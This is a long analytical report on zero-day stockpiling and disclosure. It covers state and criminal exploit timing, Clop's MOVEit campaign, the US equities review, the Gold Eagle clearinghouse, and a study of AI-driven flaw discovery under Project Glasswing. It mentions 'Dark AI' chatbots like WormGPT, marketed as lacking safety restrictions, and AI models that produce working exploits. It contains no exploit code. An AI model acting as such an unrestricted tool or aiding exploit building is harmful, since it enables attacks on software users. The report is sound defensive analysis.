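Or China may be saving access instead of exploits. Analysts widely believe that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has broken into critical infrastructure so that it can cause disruption in a conflict. An operator with a hidden foothold in a power company has already used up whatever exploit it needed to get in, and is now waiting to use the foothold.

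The fall in public reports may also have other causes. Researchers may have stopped looking for flaws in foreign products, or stopped putting their names on reports, because they fear breaking the law. China is also replacing American technology with its own, so its researchers may be spending more time on Chinese software, whose flaws wouldn't be reported to foreign vendors. The growing number of organisations submitting flaws to the state database doesn't show how serious those flaws are, since some organisations may submit many trivial ones to get certificates and contracts.

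The secrecy around the contests is harder to dismiss. Sponsors who pay millions for exploits and publish nothing have presumably given them to someone, though that could be a vendor who is quietly fixing them. The Chinese state probably holds a large supply of flaws, but whether it is deliberately holding them back is much less clear. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a state with a plentiful supply should use exploits more freely, unless it cares mainly about one very large contingency, such as a war over Taiwan. A burst of Chinese zero-day attacks during a crisis would be strong evidence for Recorded Future's view.

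### More flaws than a board can review

The American process handles flaws one at a time, which suits a government that submits a few dozen a year. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to keep, because AI will discover so many more of them. The security company Rapid7 has also called for an update to the process.

The current procedure would struggle to keep up with the number of flaws AI can find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for flaws in important software, had disclosed 2,300 in open-source projects by about September 2026, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). A board that spent one hour on each of that many flaws would need more than a year of full-time meetings. Kept flaws add to the work because the board must reconsider them every year. If agencies submitted 2,000 flaws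 a year and kept 10% of them for four years each, the board would have about 800 old flaws to review each year on top of the new ones.

Many of the reforms that critics want would add to the work of reviewing vulnerabilities. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, lists calls for private-sector members on the review body, shorter limits on how long agencies may keep a flaw, and more frequent reviews. Each is reasonable when there are a few dozen flaws to review, but would be very demanding if there were thousands.

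Reviewing flaws in batches would save time. According to an essay in Just Security, it could also reduce the scrutiny each flaw gets, and the NSA probably did not hold enough flaws to make up a batch. AI may soon find enough to fill one, but that would make the loss of scrutiny more serious, because a dangerous flaw is easier to overlook among hundreds of minor ones. It would be simpler for agencies to disclose every flaw automatically except a short list that they ask to keep, so that the board reviews only that list.

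Even a much faster board might miss the most important AI capability, because the process begins only when the government learns of a flaw. An agency with a strong AI system could wait until it needed to break into a particular network before searching the software for a way in. Until then it would have no flaw to submit, and its annual figures would not reflect any growth in its ability to attack, even if that growth were enormous. A similar problem arises if a model produces thousands of suspected flaws and nobody checks them, since it is unclear whether the government "knows" about a flaw it has never confirmed.

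### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the American government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. The White House (2026) presents it as a way to reduce duplicate searching and get urgent fixes to defenders faster. The Treasury Department runs it with help from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and companies take part voluntarily. Reports arrive through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, and staff and AI tools remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Officials quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said they were still building a way to share the flaws without leaking them.

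Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive disagreed about whether this would help. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for it, because private companies were already doing the work well and Congress had given the government's part to a different agency. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought the government could help by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it checked reports and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre had too few analysts, and that researchers around the world would keep scanning whatever they liked and reporting directly to vendors.

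Her firm, Luta Security, also argues that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. The Glasswing totals support this, since at the last count only 421 of the 2,300 disclosed flaws were known to have a patch. Gold Eagle will do little for security if it mainly adds to a backlog of flaws that maintainers can't fix fast enough.

A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a very valuable target, because a spy who broke into it could collect flaws in many products without finding any of them independently. The better Gold Eagle works, the more flaws there would be to steal. China's databases must carry the same risk.

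Companies may hesitate to share for other reasons. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the project's success depends on whether industry trusts it. In September 2026, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warned that the legal protections for companies that share were due to expire on the 30th unless Congress acted. The executive order behind the project, quoted by the law firm Paul Hastings, required the Treasury to consult the head of the NSA, among others, in setting it up, so a company might reasonably wonder whether government hackers would see its report before the patch came out.

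The government says Gold Eagle's purpose is to repair flaws. But if the NSA sees the reports, the reports could also improve the equities process by showing which of the agency's secret flaws other people have found. Officials need this information more than any other when they decide whether to keep a flaw secret, and at present they mostly have to guess.

### Comparing stockpiles in secret

States could also check directly whether they hold the same vulnerabilities. If two states secretly hold the same one, each is exposed to the other, and both might prefer to have it fixed. But neither will show the other its list to find out. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would let states compare their lists and learn only which entries match.

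The system, ExTRUST, uses multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. Each state enters its flaws in encrypted form, and the computers compare the entries and decrypt only the result. If one state holds flaws A, B and C and another holds C and D, both learn that they share C, and neither learns anything about the other's remaining flaws.

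Reinhold and colleagues assume that the participants distrust one another completely. A state can run a check at any time without permission, and no neutral authority has to operate the system. Nobody can withdraw or alter an entry. The design should protect an honest state even if all the others cheat. Reinhold and colleagues expect perhaps five states to join, since arms control agreements usually begin with a small group, but they want the system to handle more.

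Two states can match a flaw only if they describe it identically. ExTRUST therefore reduces each flaw to a standard entry that records the type of weakness, the product and version, and the name of the faulty function. One agency might still classify the login flaw as a memory error and another as a failure to check input, and the system would miss the match. Two different flaws of the same type in the same function could also produce a false match. Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

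The standard format may also let a state guess at flaws it doesn't know about, by entering thousands of plausible descriptions and seeing which ones match. Reinhold and colleagues list this kind of brute-force attack among the threats the system must withstand. AI might improve the guesses, because a model that has analyzed the code could suggest which functions are most likely to contain a flaw.

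States must also be willing to disclose what they find. Reinhold and colleagues assume that a state is more willing to give up a flaw once it knows a rival has it. But a state that learns of a match also learns that its exploit may soon stop working, which could prompt it to attack instead. ExTRUST would be safer if the states agreed beforehand to send every match straight to the vendor. They would then give up some control over their most valuable secrets, though, and each could still leave its best exploits off the list.

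## How criminals use or save rare exploits

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, steady stakes favour attacking at once. Many criminals seem to face such stakes, because a ransom is worth about as much this month as next and a gang has no war to save its exploits for. If all criminals did, a gang's silence would mean it had no good exploit, because it would already be attacking with any it had.

But some gangs do wait. Unlike a state, which has to wait for a crisis to raise the stakes, a gang can raise them itself by preparing to rob hundreds of victims at once. It may also wait until defenders are away, sell its access, or avoid victims who would bring the police. The best-documented case of a long wait is the Clop gang's attack on a program called MOVEit.

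### Clop and MOVEit

The ransomware gang Clop has been active since at least 2019 and now mostly steals data and threatens to publish it. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) describes Clop's long record of using zero-days against software that companies use to send large files. These programs hold sensitive documents and are reachable from the internet, so one exploit can yield data from many organisations. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, called it highly unusual for a ransomware gang to use zero-days consistently, given what they cost to develop.

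MOVEit Transfer is one of these file-sharing programs. On 27 May 2023, the Saturday of a US holiday weekend, Clop began an automated attack on MOVEit servers. The attack installed a small control program on each server and used it to copy files. The maker, Progress Software, warned customers on 31 May. About 2,500 servers were exposed to the internet at the time. The security company Emsisoft later counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and 95 million affected people. There were more affected organisations than exposed servers because many victims had given their data to a supplier that used MOVEit.

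The investigations firm Kroll then searched its clients' old server logs for the same activity. Kroll's *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023) reports that the activity began almost two years before the attack.

| Date | What Kroll found in the logs |
|---|---|
| 6–18 July 2021 | Slow commands, probably typed by hand, that retrieved the ID numbers of organisations using MOVEit |
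| 27 April 2022 | About two hours of similar commands, which reached two organisations within 24 seconds and so were probably automated |
| 15–16 May 2023 | About 20 hours of the same activity as in April 2022, on a much larger scale |
| 22 May 2023 | Less than 22 minutes of collecting ID numbers from several organisations |
| 27–28 May 2023 | The mass attack |

The link to Clop rests mainly on internet addresses. Other investigators had already connected the July 2021 address to Clop's attempts to break into another file-sharing product that month. The addresses used in April 2022 and mid-May 2023 came from the same block as four seen in Clop's February 2023 attack on GoAnywhere, a rival to MOVEit. Two separate links to the same gang are unlikely to be a coincidence, but they are not proof, because criminals sometimes rent the same servers one after another.

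Kroll has "high confidence" that the exploit was available and in use or testing by July 2021, but in the same analysis it also says only that Clop was "likely experimenting" at that time. Computer Weekly chose the more cautious reading and described testing as certain in April 2022 and likely in July 2021.

### Patience or unfinished work?

Clop may have delayed the MOVEit attack because it was saving a finished exploit or because it had not finished building one. Kroll favours the first explanation for at least part of the delay, since it thinks Clop had completed the MOVEit exploit by the time of the GoAnywhere attack and chose to run the two attacks in sequence. The security company Sophos instead describes the MOVEit attack as the apparent culmination of long technical refinement, and Anvilogic, another security firm, suggests that the gang waited until it had the tools it needed.

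The logs are evidence that Clop's attack was still unfinished during the first nine months, when Clop went from typing commands by hand to running them automatically. The evidence for the next thirteen months is less clear. The commands Clop ran in May 2023 matched those from April 2022, so it had evidently not spent the year improving that part of the attack. But those commands only identified the organisations. Before May 2023, Kroll reports no sign of the program that stole the files, and Clop may still have been working on it.

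Clop may have been too busy to attack, even if its preparations were complete. After the GoAnywhere attack it listed nearly 100 victims on its website, and a gang has to sort each victim's files, set a ransom and negotiate. If Clop was waiting for staff to become free, that was an ordinary delay rather than a decision to hold back.

Clop did hold back in one way. In 2021 and 2022 it reached real customers' servers but apparently took only their ID numbers. Stealing files from those few customers might have alerted Progress Software and kept Clop from stealing from all the others.

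Under the timing models, such a wait could easily be profitable. A mass attack ruins the exploit within days, so the gang gets one good use of it. Suppose the exploit has an 87% chance of lasting another year, as in the RAND data, and that money next year is worth 90% as much as money now. Waiting a year is then worthwhile if preparation raises the proceeds by at least 28%, and waiting 22 months if it raises them by about 57%. Expanding the attack from a few servers to thousands could raise proceeds by far more.

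Clop risked exposing the flaw each time it ran a test, but nobody publicly identified the activity until investigators went back over the logs after the attack. SecurityWeek reports that another company, GreyNoise, had seen possibly related scanning in early March 2023 but said so only after the attacks came to light. Researchers soon found two more flaws in MOVEit, which suggests that few people had been looking closely at it. Now that AI systems are searching so much software, a gang with a similar exploit would have more reason to use it quickly.

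### Holidays, buyers and the police

Clop told the news site BleepingComputer that it had started the attack during the long weekend. Abrams, who reported the exchange, notes that the gang often attacks on holidays, when few staff are at work. For example, it attacked users of Accellion FTA, another file-sharing product, on 23 December 2020. On the same assumptions as before, waiting a week for a holiday reduces the expected proceeds by only about half a percent, and it may gain the gang an extra day or two before anyone responds. The holiday can therefore explain why Clop attacked on 27 May rather than 22 May, but not why it had waited since 2021.

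A criminal can also profit from an exploit without carrying out the final attack. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access, often to ransomware gangs. The victim may notice nothing until the buyer acts weeks after the break-in, so an outsider who dates the attack from the ransom note would wrongly conclude that somebody had been saving the exploit. Developers can also sell or rent out the exploit itself. Allodi studied this trade in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) by infiltrating a prominent Russian criminal market. A developer who rents an exploit to many customers has little reason to save it, since the income depends on their using it.

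Fear of the police seems to influence criminals' choice of targets more than their timing. According to SC Media's *MOVEit Transfer zero-day attacks claimed by Clop ransomware*, Clop said it had deleted the data it took from governments, the military and children's hospitals. Nobody could verify this, and the United States still offered $10 million for information about the gang's members. Clop also left victims' computers working, although a researcher showed that it could have encrypted them. Clop may have done this to attract less attention, but stealing data without encrypting it is also quicker when there are hundreds of victims.

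Coveware, a firm that handles ransom negotiations, estimated that Clop could earn $75–100 million from its MOVEit attacks, even though very few victims tried to negotiate. Much of the money came from a handful of large payments, so reaching more organisations at once gave Clop a better chance of finding the few that would pay.

Clop's next large campaigns had shorter visible delays. In late September 2025, customers of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage their finances and supplies, began receiving extortion emails from Clop. Google's investigators traced malicious activity against the software back to July. Then a rival group, Shiny Hunters, published an exploit for the software and complained that Clop had used an exploit Shiny Hunters meant for its own operations. Condon and colleagues found that the published exploit did not fully match the earlier attacks, so the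 two gangs may have held different ones. Either way, a criminal who saves an exploit has to worry about other criminals as well as defenders.

### When old exploits are good enough

Most criminals never face Clop's choice because they rarely need a new exploit. Allodi and colleagues built their model of the "work-averse" attacker around this fact. If N machines exist and a share θ of them has a certain flaw, the number still open to attack after time t is

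Nθe^(−λt)

where λ is the speed at which owners install patches. The attacker earns money from these machines at almost no extra cost. A new exploit has a large initial cost, so it is worth building only when it opens up enough machines that the old one cannot reach.

Suppose each machine earns an attacker $1 and a new exploit would reach another 40,000 machines. The attacker would lose $10,000 if the exploit cost $50,000 to build, but would make $35,000 if AI reduced the cost to $5,000. A second exploit for machines the attacker already controls would add no revenue, however good it is.

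To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records from the antivirus company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers and up to three years of attacks on each. They matched each type of attack to the flaw it targeted, then checked whether pairs of attacks on the same computer targeted the same flaw. The second attack was more likely to target the old flaw than a new one until about 800 days after the first. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

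They also found that mass attackers generally used only one exploit for each version of a program. The clearest exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two. The code for the second was essentially a rearrangement of the first, so it had taken almost no work to make. This suggests that if AI makes new exploits that easy to produce, attackers may stop relying on old ones.

The findings are good evidence that mass attackers were slow to change exploits, but weaker evidence of why. The model's variables explain only about 13% of the variation in how many machines attackers targeted. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that few criminals may have had the skill to build exploits, or that suppliers may have been hard to find. Some of the repeated attacks may also have come from old self-spreading malware, which can keep attacking long after its author has lost interest. The data are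 also from 2013 or earlier and leave out attacks that Symantec did not detect.

Work aversion can hide spare capability even when no one is trying to conceal it. A gang with ten working exploits may use only the oldest because that one still earns enough money. To its victims, it looks the same as a gang that has only one. The same applies to a gang that could get new exploits from an AI system but hasn't bothered to.

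### What ransomware gangs keep private

Condon and colleagues counted 39 vulnerabilities made public in 2025 that ransomware gangs were known to have exploited by the end of the year, down from 52 in 2024. Defenders learned of 56.4% of these because criminals were already exploiting them as zero-days, up from 33% the year before. About a third of the 39 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the gangs had kept their working code to themselves.

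The rise in the zero-day share represents only about five more flaws, from roughly 17 to 22. The number of flaws without a public exploit was similar in both years, and their share rose mainly because the total fell. Related flaws also distort such small counts. Five of the 39 may come from a single company's drivers, the programs that connect hardware to an operating system. Investigators often take months to link a flaw to a ransomware gang, so the 2025 total will probably grow.

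These figures show that criminals can keep exploit code private, but not that they leave it unused, since all 39 flaws were listed because somebody had attacked with them. Better evidence of unused knowledge comes from the internal chats of the Black Basta ransomware gang, which leaked in February 2025. Most of the flaws its members discussed were already known to be under attack, but a few were on no public list of exploited flaws and had no weaponised exploit. The chats are only a hint of unused knowledge, because discussing a flaw is much easier than building an exploit for it.

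How a gang is organised probably affects whether it can save exploits. DragonForce, another ransomware group, lets outside criminals use its tools and keep 80% of the ransom. These affiliates, like clients who share a purchased exploit, have little reason to save an exploit that others in the group also have. Clop appears to run its campaigns centrally, which makes it much easier to keep an exploit secret for two years.

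### AI on criminal forums

If criminals had AI that could build new exploits, some of them might talk about it or sell it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this in 97,895 AI-related forum discussions from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely, browsed many more, and later added a sample that ran to July 2026.

Many of the AI tools on offer were hardly worth hiding. Sellers advertised "Dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT, which supposedly had no safety restrictions and sometimes had extra training in cybercrime. Forum members mostly asked for free access or complained that the code didn't work. People who said they had developed one of these products admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 32 listings about models without safety restrictions in a search of three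 forums. Twenty promoted applications like WormGPT, and in the other 12, skilled users explained how to build such tools to run on one's own computer.

Criminals mostly used ordinary commercial AI tools. Those who could already program used them to save time, while beginners got little from them. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding, but mainly for the routine software that any business needs. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

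The study may miss tools that criminals keep private, because it covers only forums that anyone can join, and it acknowledges that the most effective users may not post. It argues that if the gains were real, a market in tools, guides or services would have appeared. This is convincing for products that keep their value when copied and sold repeatedly, such as phishing kits, but much less so for exploits, because each new buyer makes discovery more likely. A gang with an AI system that produced good zero-days would be foolish to advertise it. Investigators have already reported one zero-day that criminals appear to have built with AI (described in a later section).

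The forum evidence also ends in July 2026, and the models available to criminals have improved since then.

### Whose silence is informative

We can infer the most from an absence of visible AI-built exploits among ordinary forum criminals, because they need money soon, copy one another's methods and boast about small successes. If AI let them build reliable exploits cheaply, we should expect advertisements and clumsy attacks within months. Neither had appeared by mid-2026, which is good evidence that few of them could build such exploits at that point.

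Mass attackers and ransomware affiliates would probably not leave a valuable finished exploit unused for long. A lack of new attacks therefore suggests that they have few such exploits, once investigators have had several months to trace recent break-ins. It is much weaker evidence that they can't build new ones, because old exploits may still earn them enough. It would be stronger evidence if defenders used AI to patch old flaws much faster, since attackers who could replace their exploits would then have to reveal that ability or lose income.

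When a disciplined gang like Clop is quiet, observers can infer very little about its capabilities. It apparently tested the MOVEit flaw for 22 months before the mass attack, and it can go a year or more between major campaigns. Even if AI gave it many more exploits, it might not attack more often, because it would still have to sort stolen files and negotiate with victims. Observers can also infer very little from the silence of brokers who sell access or exploits privately, since their customers carry out the visible attacks and may take the blame.

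## Records of exploited flaws and the Project Glasswing study

Any conclusion from an attacker's silence depends on how well defenders record attacks. The main public records list vulnerabilities that attackers have been caught exploiting, so an exploit that stays in a stockpile never appears on them. In 2026 AI greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders found and fixed. This should have made some secret exploits useless and given the holders of others a reason to use them before those flaws were fixed too.

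### How a flaw enters the count

Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a numbered record in an international register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Software makers and other approved organisations issue the numbers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), or a security company such as VulnCheck, can add a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws only after somebody has noticed an attack, worked out which flaw the attacker used and reported it.

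An attack can take a long time to appear in counts of exploited flaws. An older study cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that zero-day attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. At that pace, an attack that began in May 2026 would not enter the counts until March 2027.

The dates in the catalogues can also mislead. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several catalogues, dates each entry from its first listing, not from the first attack. VulnCheck treats the day a CVE record appears as the day defenders learn of the flaw. Patrick Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, admits in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the reality is more complex.

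Catalogues of exploited flaws differ in coverage. In November 2026 VulnCheck set up deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a program for medical records, in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that they drew more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws over 23 days. VulnCheck listed all eight, while CISA had listed none by early December. Decoys like these catch attackers who try every copy they can find, but are unlikely to catch a spy who breaks into one chosen hospital.

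In Google's annual count, a "zero-day" is a flaw exploited before a public patch. VulnCheck and the Glasswing study instead classify flaws by whether they were exploited on or before the day their CVE record appeared. An n-day is a flaw that attackers exploit after its disclosure.

### Who exploited zero-days in 2025

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They counted flaws rather than attacks, and some attacks on phones chained three or more flaws, so a single operation could add three to the total. Researchers also recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, which raises the count even if attackers did nothing new.

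Google's analysts could link only some of the 90 flaws to a particular kind of attacker. For the first time, they attributed more to commercial spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. They linked at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups and nine to confirmed or likely criminals, up from five in 2024.

The spyware vendors' lead fits the earlier argument that their customers have little reason to save an exploit, because the supplier will replace it. The true share may be even larger, since Charrier and colleagues think the vendors' growing secrecy hides some of their activity. North Korea's total fell from five zero-days in 2024 to none in 2025. The count doesn't show whether North Korean groups had none that year, saved the ones they had or used some that went unrecognised.

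Some exploits were not worth saving because other groups had them too. In July 2025, a Russian criminal group and at least one other group exploited the same unpatched flaw. Charrier and colleagues also think Chinese espionage groups have become better at sharing exploits, which used to stay with the best-resourced teams.

### The surge of 2026

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck's count for the year had passed 100,000 by 13 November. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Only 2.4–2.8% of the records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool.

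Issuers and other assessors rated 56% of the new finds from July to October 2026 critical or high, up from 46% in 2025. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, finders were reporting severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Attackers had also had a decade to find those flaws, so some of the flaws may have been in someone's arsenal.

The number of exploited flaws grew much less than the number disclosed. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports figures from a September 2026 analysis by Google Threat Intelligence Group. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in those eight months, compared with 127 for the whole of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

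Google's analysts attribute the rise to quick attacks on high-risk flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program than to search for unknown flaws. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more had joined by the seventh day.

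If so, the records may show an attacker with capable AI exploiting only n-days, and neither a CVE record nor a catalogue entry would identify the tool the attacker used.

VulnCheck's figures show an even smaller rise. Its *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is about 12% above the 2025 pace, based on the 884 listed for the whole of that year in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

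Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate such ratios. The CVE programme has let more organisations issue numbers, which adds records and so lowers the ratio even if attackers do nothing differently. The fall from 1.9% to 1.4% is therefore poor evidence that software became safer.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws it knew people had found with AI tools. Garrity concludes in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI is so far helping research more than exploitation. This may be right, but many of the 1,061 flaws were only months old, and attackers will probably exploit more of them later.

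It is also unclear whether attacks now come sooner after disclosure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Lbath and colleagues looked only at flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the flaw's record, and found a yearly median of 2 to 5 days since 2022. Both results can be true if attackers have become faster at exploiting older flaws but were already fast with new ones.

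### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The surge in CVE records has many causes, so it can't show how much one powerful model contributed. Project Glasswing allows a clearer comparison because Anthropic gave its strongest model to some firms and not others.

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not specifically train to break into software. Given a program and a short instruction, it reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests those guesses and reports what it found, along with a working exploit. Independent testers ranked it well ahead of the public models of the time.

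Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Many had already been using it for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese and Russian companies from all its models, and independent researchers who hunt for flaws did not get access to this one.

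Mosk (2026) used this unequal access in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* to study how the model affected defenders and attackers. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed over the same period. If disclosures tripled at firms with the model and rose by half at firms without it, the model's estimated effect would be to double disclosures.

The group with access is the twelve partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and many router makers. Mosk covers disclosures from October 2025 to September 2026, the six months before the launch and the six after it. A second comparison group is 26 large firms from outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of these firms may have joined in June, so Mosk ends that comparison at the end of May.

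### More than twice as many disclosures

Relative to the Chinese firms, disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120%. Before the launch, a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month, so the increase was about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level.

Most of the increase seems to come from new discoveries. Firms normally reserve a CVE number when they confirm a flaw and publish the record later. Clearing a backlog should have lengthened the gap between the two dates, but the median gap fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the average Glasswing firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32. Vendors also fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before.

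The size of the effect is less certain. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the increase through May was only about 40% and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The firms known to have the model had received it only a couple of months earlier. Some of the 26 may also have had it, because Anthropic gave access at launch to more than 40 other organisations it did not name.

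Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, may account for part of the increase, since Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allows for a separate jump from February, the increase attributed to Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 63%. The wider conclusion that AI helped the firms with access find many more flaws holds whichever model was responsible.

Outside researchers responded to the launch by looking for flaws in other products. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it afterward, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese vendors' products. Part of this shift may have begun before the launch. If it continues, secret exploits for products outside Glasswing will also become more likely to be discovered.

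### What happened to attacks

Mosk used the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues to measure attacks. For each flaw, Mosk checked whether the first public evidence of exploitation appeared within a fixed time after the CVE record. Without that limit, recent flaws would look safer just because attackers had less time to use them.

| Outcome at Glasswing firms | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
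|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.92 points from 1.42% | Down 0.61 points from 1.64%, within chance |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.78 points from 1.73%, within chance | Down 1.24 points from 1.89% |
| Share already exploited at publication | Down 0.85 points from 1.20% | Down 0.87 points from 1.42% |
| Number exploited within three months | No estimate | No clear change |

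The headline result, a fall of about two thirds in the share of flaws exploited within a month, comes from a comparison with Chinese firms that is based on few attacks. In the period Mosk used, only eight flaws in Chinese products had evidence of exploitation within three months, compared with 59 in Glasswing products. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also appears late, a median of 175 days after publication. Because the group with access has only 13 firms, Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established.

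The finding that the number of exploited flaws did not change comes from the other comparison group and covers only flaws published through May 2026, less than two months after the launch. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months.

These two results are compatible because new disclosures can lower the share without reducing attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed roughly 380 flaws a month, so 6.5 exploited ones made up 1.7%. If AI adds 470 flaws a month, the number Mosk's estimate implies for the whole group, and attackers use none of them, the share falls to about 0.8%, although the firms' customers suffer as many attacks as before.

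The share of zero-days is especially likely to fall in this way. Firms often learn of a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack that used it. A flaw that AI finds by scanning code, almost by definition, wasn't discovered through an attack. Adding thousands of these flaws to the total therefore lowers the share that attacks revealed. Mosk adjusts for the type and severity of each flaw but can't adjust for how it was found.

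A public scoring system that predicts exploitation rated the new flaws about as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. But early scores depend largely on a flaw's visible features, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone was interested in using it.

### Why six months is too short

The more hopeful possibility is pre-emption, in which defenders fix flaws before attackers can find and use them. If Glasswing had this effect, both the number of zero-days in its members' products and their share of the total should eventually fall. Mosk found no clear change in the number.

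One would expect that so soon after the launch, even if pre-emption works. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September 2026. Fixing a flaw in May prevents an attack that somebody would have built next year, which nobody can count yet.

The numbers are also too small to reliably distinguish the effect of pre-emption from chance. The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. If pre-emption removed a quarter of them, the expected total would be 18. But a total of 18 or fewer would occur about one time in eight even if nothing had changed.

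Mosk estimates that zero-day attacks fell by about 29%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 73% to a rise of 84%, so "did not change" does not show that they stayed level.

### Unknown to attackers, or in a stockpile?

Mosk concludes that the added flaws were ones "that attackers were not using", and at one point suggests that Mythos Preview helped defenders uncover flaws attackers had not yet found. The evidence reasonably supports the first claim, at least for detected use. The second claim does not follow from the first, because an attacker may know of a flaw and be saving a finished exploit for it.

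Suppose a browser has 2,000 flaws unknown to its vendor, and an intelligence agency has exploits for 20 of them. The vendor then uses AI to find and fix 400 of the flaws. If the agency's 20 are as easy to find as the others, it loses four exploits on average. The public sees 400 patches for flaws with no observed attacks, just as it would if the agency had no exploits.

Only the agency would know the difference, and it has no reason to announce its losses. The US Equities Review Board could probably count how many of the flaws it chose to keep secret were found through Glasswing, but that count would be secret too.

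Old logs might show that someone was exploiting a flaw before it was patched, as they did with MOVEit, but they hold no record of an exploit that was kept in reserve and never used. Only a leak on the scale of the Shadow Brokers, or an unusually candid former official, would reveal that a patch from 2026 had made an unused exploit stop working.

The wider records have the same problem. Lbath and colleagues think defenders may have kept up with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale, or may be using it in ways the catalogues don't capture. They conclude that the records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

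### Did holders hurry to use their exploits?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a forum post titled *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* suggested that Glasswing could set off a wave of attacks. As in the timing models, agencies and hackers would expect defenders to find their secret flaws, so they would use the exploits while they still worked.

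If many holders had done this openly, zero-day attacks should have jumped from about April 2026, most of all against the operating systems, browsers and network equipment that Glasswing firms make. Most of the attacks should have come before the patches, and some should have looked wasteful because they used excellent exploits on ordinary targets. The number of attacks should then have fallen as the old stock ran out.

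The counts show no such jump. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 116 of the 495 newly listed flaws (23.43%) by the day their records appeared. The figure for 2025 was 28.96% of 884, or about 128 per half-year. Of the flaws that CISA added to its catalogue within 90 days of their records appearing, 24–30% were added by the day the record appeared in every year since 2022, with no trend.

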